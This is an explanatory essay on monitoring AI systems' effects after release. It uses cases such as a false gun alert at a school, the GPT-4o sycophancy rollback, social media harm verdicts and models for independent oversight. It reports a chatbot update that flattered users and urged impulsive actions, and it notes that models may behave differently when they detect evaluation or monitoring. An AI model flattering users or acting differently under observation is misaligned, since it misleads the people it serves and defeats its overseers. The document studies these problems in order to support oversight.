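# Monitoring the effects of AI systems on society after release

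## What monitoring after release involves

Monitoring after release, which specialists call post-deployment monitoring, means finding out how an AI system affects people once it is in everyday use. It resembles the work of drug regulators who monitor medicines already on sale and of boards that investigate transport accidents.

On 20 October 2025, a student was outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, holding a bag of chips. The school district uses Omnilert software to search images from some 9,500 school cameras for guns, and at 7:04 p.m. the software sent an alert. According to the timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and community update* (2025), three safety officials reviewed the alert and cancelled it within two minutes. At 7:17 the principal, who had not noticed the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local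 precinct. Police arrived at 7:23 and drew their guns on the student. The Baltimore Banner reported that the state's inspector general for education later found that a person enlarging the picture on a phone could overlook the text message cancelling the alert.

A test before the sale could have measured how often the detector mistakes a hand or a snack for a gun. It could not have revealed this harm, because staff had already caught the detector's mistake and the harm came from a text message, a phone screen and a principal acting on old information.

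Monitoring aims to find harms of this kind, work out how common they are and get someone to fix them. Getting harms fixed matters a good deal. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) point out in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that incident reporting in healthcare works best when standard corrective actions follow it. They add that accident investigation has sharply reduced transport deaths, but only in high-income countries.

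### Why tests before release fall short

AI developers' tests of their systems are useful but limited. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-4, starts from these limits. Testers mostly work in controlled settings. An AI system can also give different outputs to the same input, so it may pass a test once and fail it the next time. And some models can detect when they are being evaluated, so they may behave differently when they are not.

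Variation in outputs is a bigger problem at scale. Suppose a chatbot does something dangerous once in 100,000 conversations. A test of 10,000 conversations has less than a one in ten chance of catching it, but in a service that handles ten million conversations a day, it will happen about a hundred times every day.

Settings and combinations of systems vary too. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and occasionally to request a confirmation check first. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). A test of one car at one dark signal would have gone well. The SFCTA, the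 county's transportation authority, describes worse disruption that day, with over 1,500 robotaxis stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes and at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve the car by hand.

Other harms, if they exist, occur in the people who use the system. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists (doctors who examine the bowel with a camera) at four Polish centres that had introduced software to point out suspicious growths. The researchers looked only at examinations done without the software. The doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these examinations in the three months before the software was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after. The researchers did not randomise anyone, so the season or a different mix of patients could explain the fall.

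Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. Their 13 doctors performed 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with the software. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before that period and 27.2% after it. The margin of error for that group includes a fall of about five percentage points, so the Norwegian result weakens the Polish one but doesn't refute it. Testing the software alone can't settle the dispute, which is about how months of use affect doctors.

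### The people involved and the things they count

The provider of an AI system is the company that develops it or puts it on the market, which at Kenwood was Omnilert. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work, in this case the school district. An independent monitor tracks the system's effects and answers to neither the provider nor the deployer. The inspector general came closest to that role, but only after the event and several complaints. The delay made earlier events harder to verify. Investigators were told that administrators had received in-person training before the system went live, but they got no attendance logs and could not confirm it.

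An incident is an event in which an AI system contributes to actual harm, such as the armed stop of the student, who is now in therapy. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. If the precinct had learned of the cancellation on its own and called the officers back, Kenwood would have had a near miss.

Measuring how often a harm occurs requires two more terms. Exposure is the number of people, conversations or decisions in which a given harm could have occurred, and the harm rate is the number of harms divided by exposure. The Maryland district's staff have received thousands of Omnilert alerts since 2023. If there had been 5,000 alerts and one had ended with police pointing guns at an innocent student, the harm rate would be one in 5,000. The inspector general reported that fewer than 1% of alerts required a call to the police, but this figure measures workload rather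 than how many of the calls were mistaken.

Rates also matter to the main unresolved dispute in the case. The inspector general found that the software showed no bias, reasoning that it follows moving objects and does not consider race. The student's grandfather still believes that race played a part in the alert, and perhaps in the principal's decision to act on it. A system that ignores race can still make more mistakes about one group than another. Finding out would require comparing false alerts per student in each group, and what staff did about them.

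A monitor can learn of harms through passive or active surveillance. Passive surveillance means waiting for others to send in reports, as the inspector general did. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a larger passive system. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a system that detects events in international news, using a service that processes over 150,000 articles a day. The system misses harms that no journalist writes about. Active surveillance means looking for harms with samples, surveys, tests or linked records. For example, someone could draw a random sample of the Omnilert alerts and trace what happened after each. Pedersen and colleagues used active surveillance when they took their data from a national registry that records examinations whether or not anything went wrong.

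### What counts as an incident

Some people use "incident" more broadly than the narrow sense above. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents, and reports that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. Two of the best-known definitions differ on whether harm has to occur.

The OECD's *Name it to tame it* sets out the narrower one. An AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm of one of these kinds:

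- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An event that "could plausibly lead" to such harm is an AI hazard and is counted separately. The EU AI Act's category of "serious incident" also mainly covers harm that has occurred.

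The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, has a broader scope. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The definition includes "alleged" because inclusion in the database is not a ruling on who is right. To decide whether AI is implicated, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. For an event to count as near harm, something outside the system must have prevented the harm. A robot's abnormal movement would count if a nearby worker had to cut the power, but usually not if the robot detected the movement and shut itself down.

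In one of the guide's examples, a fraudster uses AI to clone a voice, and a bank employee steps in as the victim is about to transfer money. This is an incident under the database's definition but only a hazard under the OECD's, unless the victim's fright counts as a harm to health, which is arguable.

The difference can change the apparent trend. If ten such transfers go through in a month and bank staff stop another 40, the OECD's wording gives ten incidents and 40 hazards, while the database's gives 50 incidents, assuming somebody documents them all. If the banks then train their staff, and five transfers go through and 45 fail the next month, the OECD's count of incidents halves while the database's stays at 50. The OECD's count is better for measuring damage, and the database's is better for noticing early that fraudsters have a new tool. Comparing a total from one with a total from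 the other is misleading.

Neither definition works well for harm that has no single event behind it. Atherton and McGregor classify a study that reports a pattern, but no identifiable cases, as an "issue" and not as an incident. If the Polish doctors did lose some of their skill, no incident report would show it, because each missed growth looks like an ordinary miss. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unsolved how to count harm from one model when it is spread across many people, and whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. Monitoring that only counts incidents will therefore miss some of the harms that affect the most people.

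### Three kinds of information

A monitor should collect information on more than incidents. Stein and colleagues distinguish three kinds of information, and Stein and Dunlop (2024) put each as a plain question in *Safe beyond sale*.

Model integration and usage information shows who uses AI: which applications contain a given model, in which industries and regions, and how heavily they use it. The companies that host models usually have this information. A host could report the volume of requests from each industry.

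Application usage information describes how AI is used. It includes the purpose of requests, such as therapy or screening job applications, and whether the application can use tools such as a web browser. Application developers usually hold this information.

Impact and incident information is used to identify which harms AI causes. It includes incidents, near misses, surveys of affected people, and indicators such as employment or income inequality. No company holds all of it, and much of it is held by people who never used the system.

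Stein and colleagues argue that the value lies in linking the three. When AI is used to screen job applications, for example, nobody involved can see the whole problem. A rejected applicant knows the outcome but may not know that AI was involved. The maker of the recruiting software knows how often employers use it to screen people. The model's host may be able to see that several competing recruiting products run on the same model, in which case a bias in that model would affect an applicant at one employer after another.

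The information needed to calculate the harm rate is split in the same way. Companies hold most of the information about exposure, and the people affected hold much of the information about harm, so a monitor has to get both, which is hard at present. Pratt and Tanjaya, in *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, found that the providers of large general-purpose models collect some information on effects after release but generally do not share it, either in detail or in aggregate. Companies have reasons for this, some better than others. Users expect privacy, and competitors could use figures on who buys what. Models that anyone can download are even harder to monitor, since many small operators may run them without the developer knowing who they are.

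### The state of the methods

NIST AI 800-4, published in March 2026, is the fullest official account of the field's progress. Rao and colleagues held three workshops in April and May 2025, one with 33 federal staff, one with 26 outside experts and one with 157 participants, and they reviewed 87 papers. From these sources they derived six categories of monitoring and a long list of difficulties. The table lists some of these difficulties.

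| Category | Question | A difficulty from the workshops or papers |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Correct answers to check outputs against are often late, costly or missing |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service? | Logs lie scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people and of high quality? | Little research on how people change their behaviour as they use it |
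| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Models may behave differently under monitoring |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to laws and directives? | Many organisations do not watch for breaches of their terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Logs of single incidents do not capture diffuse harm |

Their central finding is that people across the field agree on the need for monitoring, but best practices, validated methods and even a common vocabulary are still "nascent". One participant said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." These findings come from notes, not recordings, and show what practitioners find difficult. They don't measure how much monitoring companies do or how well they do it. Still, many of the participants are people who would use a validated method if they had one. Human factors took up a larger share of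 the workshop comments than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues read as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the subject. The Kenwood case would largely be a matter of human factors.

NIST AI 800-4 covers the AI system and the components that interact with it directly. To keep the task manageable, it leaves out societal indicators, broader economic trends and the spread of AI through the economy. Even its "large-scale impacts" category concerns properties of the system that have wide effects, not the condition of the people affected. The workshops did not settle who should do the monitoring, and one participant asked how anyone could trust the compliance checks that companies run on themselves.

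A body outside the company monitors a released AI system in roughly this order. It secures funding and powers that neither the provider nor the deployer controls. It then turns a concern into a question it can measure and gets access to the evidence. It gathers reports from companies and the public and searches them for patterns. Next, it measures how often the harm occurs and how it affects people's rights, and looks for behaviour that nobody thought to ask about. Finally, it establishes the cause and presses whoever can fix the problem to do so.

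## Why engagement figures miss harm

AI companies constantly measure how much people use their products and how much they like them. These engagement metrics include the share of users who return each day, the time they spend and the share of answers they rate with a thumbs-up. Because companies have so much of this data, they may use it in place of monitoring for harm, on the assumption that people abandon products that hurt them. In April 2025, OpenAI trusted such metrics over the doubts of some of its own testers and released a model update that it had to withdraw within days.

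### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI updated it every few months. Each update included reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

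A thumbs-down is a useful signal because it usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that training its model on these ratings, along with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding back sycophancy, the tendency of a model to please the user at the expense of good advice. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions.

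OpenAI's checks before the release mostly looked good. They included an A/B test, which compares users given a new version with users of the old one. OpenAI's A/B tests track thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the people who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed sycophancy for some time, but none of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' unease and released the update.

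The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model's behavior was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Staff had built many candidate updates, and one called HH won the A/B test. Four employees said that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH praised users too much and was too eager to keep the conversation going, and opened a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Users complained publicly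 as soon as the update was released. One mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and the chatbot replied that the idea had potential.

OpenAI's account goes against its own interest, so it is good evidence that the company used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, launched the model because of favourable user data and had not run a sycophancy test. The account does not mention a rise in return rates, a claim that comes from four unnamed employees cited by the Times.

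The two accounts also describe the rollback differently. OpenAI wrote that users got back an earlier version with "more balanced responses". Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify that version as GG, the update from late March, and say it was one of the versions that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

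The HH case is strong evidence that engagement metrics can favour a version that its maker soon judges unfit for use, but neither account counts the people HH harmed, so the case doesn't show how much damage it did. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. It does not attribute these cases to HH, which was in use for only a few days.

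### How use and harm come apart

People may return to a product because of the harm it does them. Someone who is losing touch with reality may prefer a chatbot that agrees with them to a friend who doesn't. Researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed another 981 people for a month. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use caused these outcomes, since lonely people may talk to chatbots more. But either way, heavy use isn't good evidence that a person is doing well.

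The same problem can make a safety improvement look like a commercial failure. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5. The new model was less validating, and outside psychiatrists found it better at detecting mental health problems. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

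The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Verdicts Highlight the Role of Meta and YouTube's Design in Harm to Minors* describes internal data from 2023 on an Instagram feature that suggested accounts to follow. Over three months, the feature recommended adult groomers to nearly two million minors, and 22% of these recommendations led to a follow request. Anyone who judged the feature by follow requests alone would have counted those requests as successes.

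Averages also hide small groups. Suppose a company runs an A/B test with 100,000 users in each arm and counts serious harms as well as return visits.

| Outcome | Old version | New version | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who return the next day | 50,000 (50%) | 51,000 (51%) | 4.5 |
| Users who suffer a serious harm | 10 (0.01%) | 20 (0.02%) | 1.8 |

The last column gives z, which is each difference divided by its standard error, or roughly the size of difference that chance alone would typically produce. By convention, researchers call a result clear when z is above about 2. For the return rate, the standard error is √(0.505 × 0.495 × 2/100,000), or about 0.22 percentage points, so a rise of one point gives a z of about 4.5. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 100,000 tests. For rare events, the standard error of the difference between two counts is about the square root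 of their sum. The counts here add up to 30, so the standard error is √30, or about 5.5, and a difference of ten gives a z of about 1.8. Chance would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time.

So the company can be certain that people like the new version without knowing whether it is twice as dangerous. If the new version does double the harm, a test of this size has only about a 45% chance of giving a clear result. Raising that to 80% would take about 235,000 users in each arm. Even if all ten of the extra victims stopped using the product, the return rate would fall only from 51% to 50.99%, too little to reveal the problem. If the company released the new version to 800 million people, the number of weekly users ChatGPT had reached in 2025, the same increase in risk would harm another 80,000 of them.

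After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The estimate doesn't show whether ChatGPT contributed to their condition, but all of them could stop using it with little effect on daily use figures.

Engagement metrics cover only users, so they miss harm to anyone else. The student at Kenwood High School did not use Omnilert's software and so could not have given it a thumbs-down. A rejected job applicant is not a user of the screening tool that the employer bought. When a fraudster clones somebody's voice, the metrics count the fraudster as a satisfied customer.

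### Does use reveal what people want?

There is a serious case for engagement metrics. Economists have long given more weight to what people do (revealed preferences) than to what they say in surveys (stated preferences). People's survey answers commit them to nothing, may not predict their behaviour and may reflect what they think the researcher wants to hear. Someone who opens a chatbot every day is giving up time for it, and an outsider who claims they don't really want it needs good evidence. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, used a version of this argument when she told the Times that returning users show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". That is probably true of most users most of the time.

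Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested the argument in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* by asking people whether they wanted the posts that an engagement-driven algorithm picked for them. They studied Twitter, now X, which ranked posts by predicting whether a user would reply, repost, linger and so on. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users, who installed a browser extension. For each user, the researchers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users rated all of these tweets in random order, reporting the emotions in each one, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

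The table compares the tweets the algorithm chose with the most recent tweets. Differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how much the ratings of the recent tweets varied.

| Outcome | Difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger in the political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of the political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
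| Anger that readers felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness that readers felt | +0.12 |
| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Readers' feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Wish to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection of tweets overall, a result that defenders of revealed preference can point to. But they liked its political tweets less than the ones they would have seen without it. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so time spent rose even though the algorithm was choosing political tweets that people said they didn't want.

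Most of these effects are modest, and the study measured reactions to single tweets at one point in time. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. Milli and colleagues note that an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on how users felt about the other political side. The study is therefore better evidence about what people want than about lasting harm.

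More recent work suggests that some kinds of engagement reveal preferences better than others. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the personal values stated by 715 American X users with the values expressed in the posts on their feeds. The accounts people chose to follow matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The posts the algorithm promoted had a slight negative correlation with their values (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats, and in a repeat of the study it disappeared for Republicans.

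Likes and reposts also matched people's values. Replies matched them much less, perhaps because people often reply to things that annoy them. Yet X can give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suspect that this creates a loop in which users argue with posts and are then shown more posts to argue with. They haven't tested that explanation directly, and their data on individual behaviour came from only 149 people.

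Asking people what they want does not measure harm either. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the tweets by users' stated wishes, the resulting selection was less angry and less partisan. However, nearly all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Readers would have rated this selection highly in a satisfaction survey, but the survey would have left out the views of the people under attack.

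### Usage counts as a measure of exposure

Engagement data is also useful because usage counts supply the denominator for a harm rate. Without knowing how many people had long conversations with a chatbot, nobody can tell whether 50 crises are many or few. Monitors should therefore have these counts, but they need to use them with care.

A harm rate has to be based on the kind of use in which the harm occurs. OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations, so the rate for that failure should be based on the number of long conversations rather than the number of weekly users. Even with the right denominator, the rate will be wrong if the harms are poorly counted. The Times's 50 or so cases are only those that reporters managed to find, so the rate of one in 16 million that comes from dividing them by 800 million weekly users may be too low.

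Harm per hour of use is also a misleading measure when a product's flaw increases use. Suppose 100 people are harmed over a million hours of use. An update then makes the chatbot more flattering, use doubles to two million hours, and 150 people are harmed. Harm per hour has fallen by a quarter, even though 50 more people were harmed. Counting harms per person as well as per hour would reveal the problem.

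Usage counts are also good for checking whether people use a safeguard. The Knight-Georgetown Institute reports that screen-time limits and "take a break" reminders on social media often had take-up below 2% among minors. Meta had correctly projected that 99% of teenagers would not opt in to the break reminders. The public learns very little from a company's announcement of such a feature unless the company also publishes the take-up.

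### Meta's deactivation study and the 2026 verdicts

A more direct way to study harm is to see how people fare without the product. According to The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege*, Meta tried this in 2020 with Project Mercury, in which its scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to measure the effect of deactivating Facebook. People who stopped using it for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The account comes from a filing by lawyers for school districts suing Meta and other platforms. The lawyers allege that Meta then called off further work and internally dismissed the findings as tainted by the "existing media narrative", although a staff member insisted they were valid.

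Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed. The objection has some merit. People know when they have given up Facebook, and those who have read that social media is bad for them may report feeling better because they expect to. A week is also a short time, and The National gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the effect. Still, these are reasons to run a better study, with a longer break and outcomes that depend less on what people expect. When The National reported the allegations in November 2025, the underlying documents were not public and Meta was asking the court to strike them.

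Two juries reached verdicts on related claims in March 2026. In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman identified in court as K.G.M. had sued Meta and YouTube, alleging that their platforms hooked her in childhood and worsened her mental health problems. The Superior Court of California's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) and an identical form for YouTube record the jury's findings that each company was negligent in designing or running its platform, that it failed to warn of the danger, and that both failings were a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. The jurors split ten to two on every question, according to Good Morning America. They awarded $6 million in damages, half of it punitive.

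The verdict concerned one person and did not establish how many other young users the platforms have harmed, or at what rate. Nor did it settle what the companies knew, because jurors could answer yes on the form if a company either knew of the danger or should "reasonably have known" of it. Meta responded that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", which doesn't really contradict the jury, since a substantial factor need not be the only one. Both companies have appealed, as ABC News reported in *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

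In the New Mexico case, the jury found that Meta had both misled consumers about safety and endangered children, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era of Social Media Platform Liability*. It imposed $5,000 per violation, or $375 million in total. That implies 75,000 breaches of the law, which is not the number of children injured.

In August the judge ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million. As Huamani and Schuettler (2026) describe in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, he likened the platforms to factories and the psychological harm to pollution, and limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month. The order treats time spent, which a company would normally count as success, as something to limit because too much can harm users. It applies only in New Mexico, and Meta said it would appeal.

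Settlements have since kept several other cases from reaching a verdict. In August, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to end a trial over claims by 47 states about social media addiction, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial over teen* (2026). In the second Los Angeles trial, Meta, TikTok and YouTube had all settled with the two teenage plaintiffs by the end of October, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). Reuters reported Snap's settlement on 2 November.

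The lawsuits have nevertheless made internal figures public. The Knight-Georgetown Institute compared documents from the lawsuits with the risk assessments that Meta and TikTok publish under the EU's Digital Services Act, and found that the companies' public claims about safety consistently differed from their own data.

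## Making the monitor independent

Meta and the school districts suing it disagree about why the company stopped Project Mercury, its study of people who gave up Facebook for a week. Whatever the reason, Meta owned the study, so no outsider could finish it or publish the results.

An independent monitor should be able to carry on when the company would rather it didn't. But almost any body that studies a company will call itself independent, so it helps to ask who holds each of six powers:

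- choosing the questions
- paying for the work
- appointing and dismissing the people who do it
- controlling the data
- delaying or vetoing publication
- ending the work

A monitor's contracts, governing statutes and budget usually show how independent it is, and one bad term can undo several good ones. Suppose a company lets a university choose its own questions and publish whatever it likes, but selects the data itself. The company can leave out the conversations in which users came to harm, and the university will then reach the wrong conclusion even though it reports its findings honestly.

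### Why the NTSB left the Department of Transportation

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, became independent in stages. From 1940 the Civil Aeronautics Board both investigated air accidents and wrote safety rules, according to Aero Corner's *What Is the NTSB?* If one of its rules had contributed to a crash, the board would have had to find fault with itself. In 1958 Congress created the agency that became the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), today's aviation regulator, and in 1967 it gave accident investigation to the new NTSB.

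That did not fully solve the problem, because Congress put both bodies in the new Department of Transportation. Lush and Hinton explain in *National Transportation Safety Board* that the NTSB was independent in name but got its funding and administrative support through the department. The department therefore controlled the money of investigators who might find fault with its own rules or operations. In 1974 Congress made the NTSB a separate agency. According to the NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*, Congress reasoned that an investigating agency must be "totally separate and independent from any other".

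The NTSB has five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms for five-year terms. Fixed terms reduce political pressure but don't remove it. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed the vice-chair, Alvin Brown, before Brown's term ended.

The NTSB cannot make rules or punish anyone. It identifies the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, and the FAA or an airline decides whether to adopt them. Its investigators therefore have no rules of their own to defend, and they don't have to weigh safety against the cost to airlines. For similar reasons, NASA rather than the FAA runs the confidential system pilots use to report safety problems.

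The drawback is that recipients can ignore the NTSB's recommendations. By August 2024, the NTSB had issued about 15,500 recommendations and closed about 12,700 of them. Recipients had acted on 82% of the closed recommendations, or about two-thirds of all those issued. That is a high share for a body that cannot compel anyone to act, although some recipients might have made the changes anyway.

An AI regulator that also monitors harm has the same conflict of interest that the old Civil Aeronautics Board had. If the regulator has accepted a chatbot's safeguards as adequate, evidence that the chatbot harms people is also evidence that the regulator made a mistake.

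### The 2020 Facebook and Instagram election studies

Researchers studying a social media feed often need the company's help even to begin. The largest attempt to get that help and stay independent started in 2020, when Meta, then called Facebook, agreed to work with outside academics to study how its platforms affected that year's US election. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University chose 15 other academics, and Meta could not veto their choices. Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from the company.

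The academics and Meta's researchers designed the studies together, and Meta reviewed the plans for legal, privacy and practical problems. Meta then recruited users and changed what they saw, while NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, asked them about their political views. Meta's staff prepared the data and ran most of the initial analyses. The academics reviewed the code, watched some analyses on a shared screen and, where possible, repeated them on data without identifying details. They also wrote the papers and had the final say over them. Meta could ask for changes only to protect confidential or personal information.

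The project had its own observer, Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, whom Meta did not pay. He observed 350 online meetings and conducted 41 interviews. He told Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, that he considered the studies rigorous and trustworthy but did not think others should copy the arrangement, because the academics had "independence by permission" from Meta.

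One of his reasons was that Meta limited the questions the academics could study. They could test the removal of existing features, for example by showing people the newest posts first instead of the algorithm's selection, but could not invent new features that might reduce polarisation. The studies could therefore examine whether a feature did harm, but not whether Meta could build something better.

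Another was access to data. The academics had refused to become temporary Meta employees, so they could not see the raw data. One team asked for network data showing who followed whom, and Meta refused. After the journal *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that they could have used network data after all, and that another paper in the project was using a different kind. Wagner couldn't tell whether Meta had withheld something or the two sides had misunderstood each other. Former employees told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. This seriously handicaps outsiders, who can't ask precise questions because they don't know what data a company records.

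Even the data that Meta provided had gaps. For a study of political advertising, the academics had planned to report how many minutes a day people spent on Facebook and Instagram. Meta considered the minutes sensitive business information and released only each person's use relative to the average. A reader could see that one person used Facebook twice as much as another, but not whether that person spent ten minutes a day on it or two hours.

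Meta also influenced the order of the papers. Its researchers expected the experiments to show small effects and recommended finishing the papers on them first. The experiments were also quicker to analyse, and the academics agreed to the order, so it doesn't prove that Meta was seeking good publicity. The first four papers, published in July 2023, did bring it some. One headline read "So maybe Facebook didn't ruin politics". Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, said the papers added to the evidence that its platforms alone do not cause harmful polarisation. Hendrix and Barrett (2024), in *The Politics of Social Media Research*, call this a straw man, since serious critics say that social media contributes to polarisation, not that it is the only cause.

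The most damaging criticism is that Meta had temporarily changed its algorithm to reduce polarisation while the researchers were collecting their data. Meta called these changes "break glass" measures. According to *Reply to González-Bailón et al*, none of the original papers explicitly mentioned them. The experiments compared the algorithm's feed with alternatives, so if the algorithm was unusually safe at the time, they would tend to understate the harm it normally does. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) describes an independent analysis which found that the research made Meta's platforms look better at curbing misinformation than they usually were.

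### The researchers' reply

The academics deny that Meta controlled their findings. They made the final decisions on design and interpretation, and they hired their own press team. When Meta wanted to release Clegg's statement before the papers, Stroud and Tucker objected and Meta held it back. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025) "strongly disagree" that research of this kind gave companies control over the coding of variables (how researchers sort raw data into categories). They also deny that the research was part of an effort to absolve the platforms.

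The project also has a practical defence. Its members told Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* (2023) that it showed the value of making such data available. Wagner agrees that the academics probably had no other way to run these experiments in 2020. One experiment involved paying more than 35,000 people to deactivate their accounts, and a university would struggle to recruit that many users on its own.

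The reply is convincing about the conclusions, which the academics do seem to have controlled, but less convincing about the data. González-Bailón and Lazer themselves call it a problem that companies have so much power over access. Wagner's published verdict was that independence by permission "is not independent at all", as Times Higher Education reports.

Meta could also decide whether the work would continue. It said it had no plans to allow another wave of election research in 2024, and that August it closed CrowdTangle, a tool that outsiders used to follow activity on Facebook and Instagram. Luca Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine learning ethics team, gives other examples in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (2026). In 2021, Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising, and in 2023, Twitter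 ended free data access for academics. Belli adds that chatbots are harder to study than social media because only the user and the company can see a conversation.

### Four existing bodies

Several kinds of outside bodies now oversee AI or social media companies. The four below show different ways to divide oversight powers, though none has tracking AI's effects on the public as its main job.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading AI models before and after release. It is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and receives £66 million a year.

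The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Act allows the Commission to demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and fine the provider.

Meta's Oversight Board rules on disputes about posts on Meta's platforms. Meta funds it through an irrevocable trust, so the company can't take back money it has paid in, but it can decline to add more. Under the board's charter, the trustees may dismiss a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for a ruling.

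METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, relies on donations. It says it has not accepted payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free model access and computing credits.

| Power | AISI | EU AI Office | Oversight Board | METR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the questions | AISI, within its government remit | The Commission, within the AI Act | The board, from users' appeals and Meta's referrals | METR |
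| Paying | The UK government | The EU budget | Meta, through the trust | Donors |
| Appointing and dismissing | The government | The Commission | The trustees | METR's own board |
| Controlling the data | Companies, which share voluntarily | Companies, which the Commission can compel | Meta, which can refuse some requests | Companies, which share by agreement |
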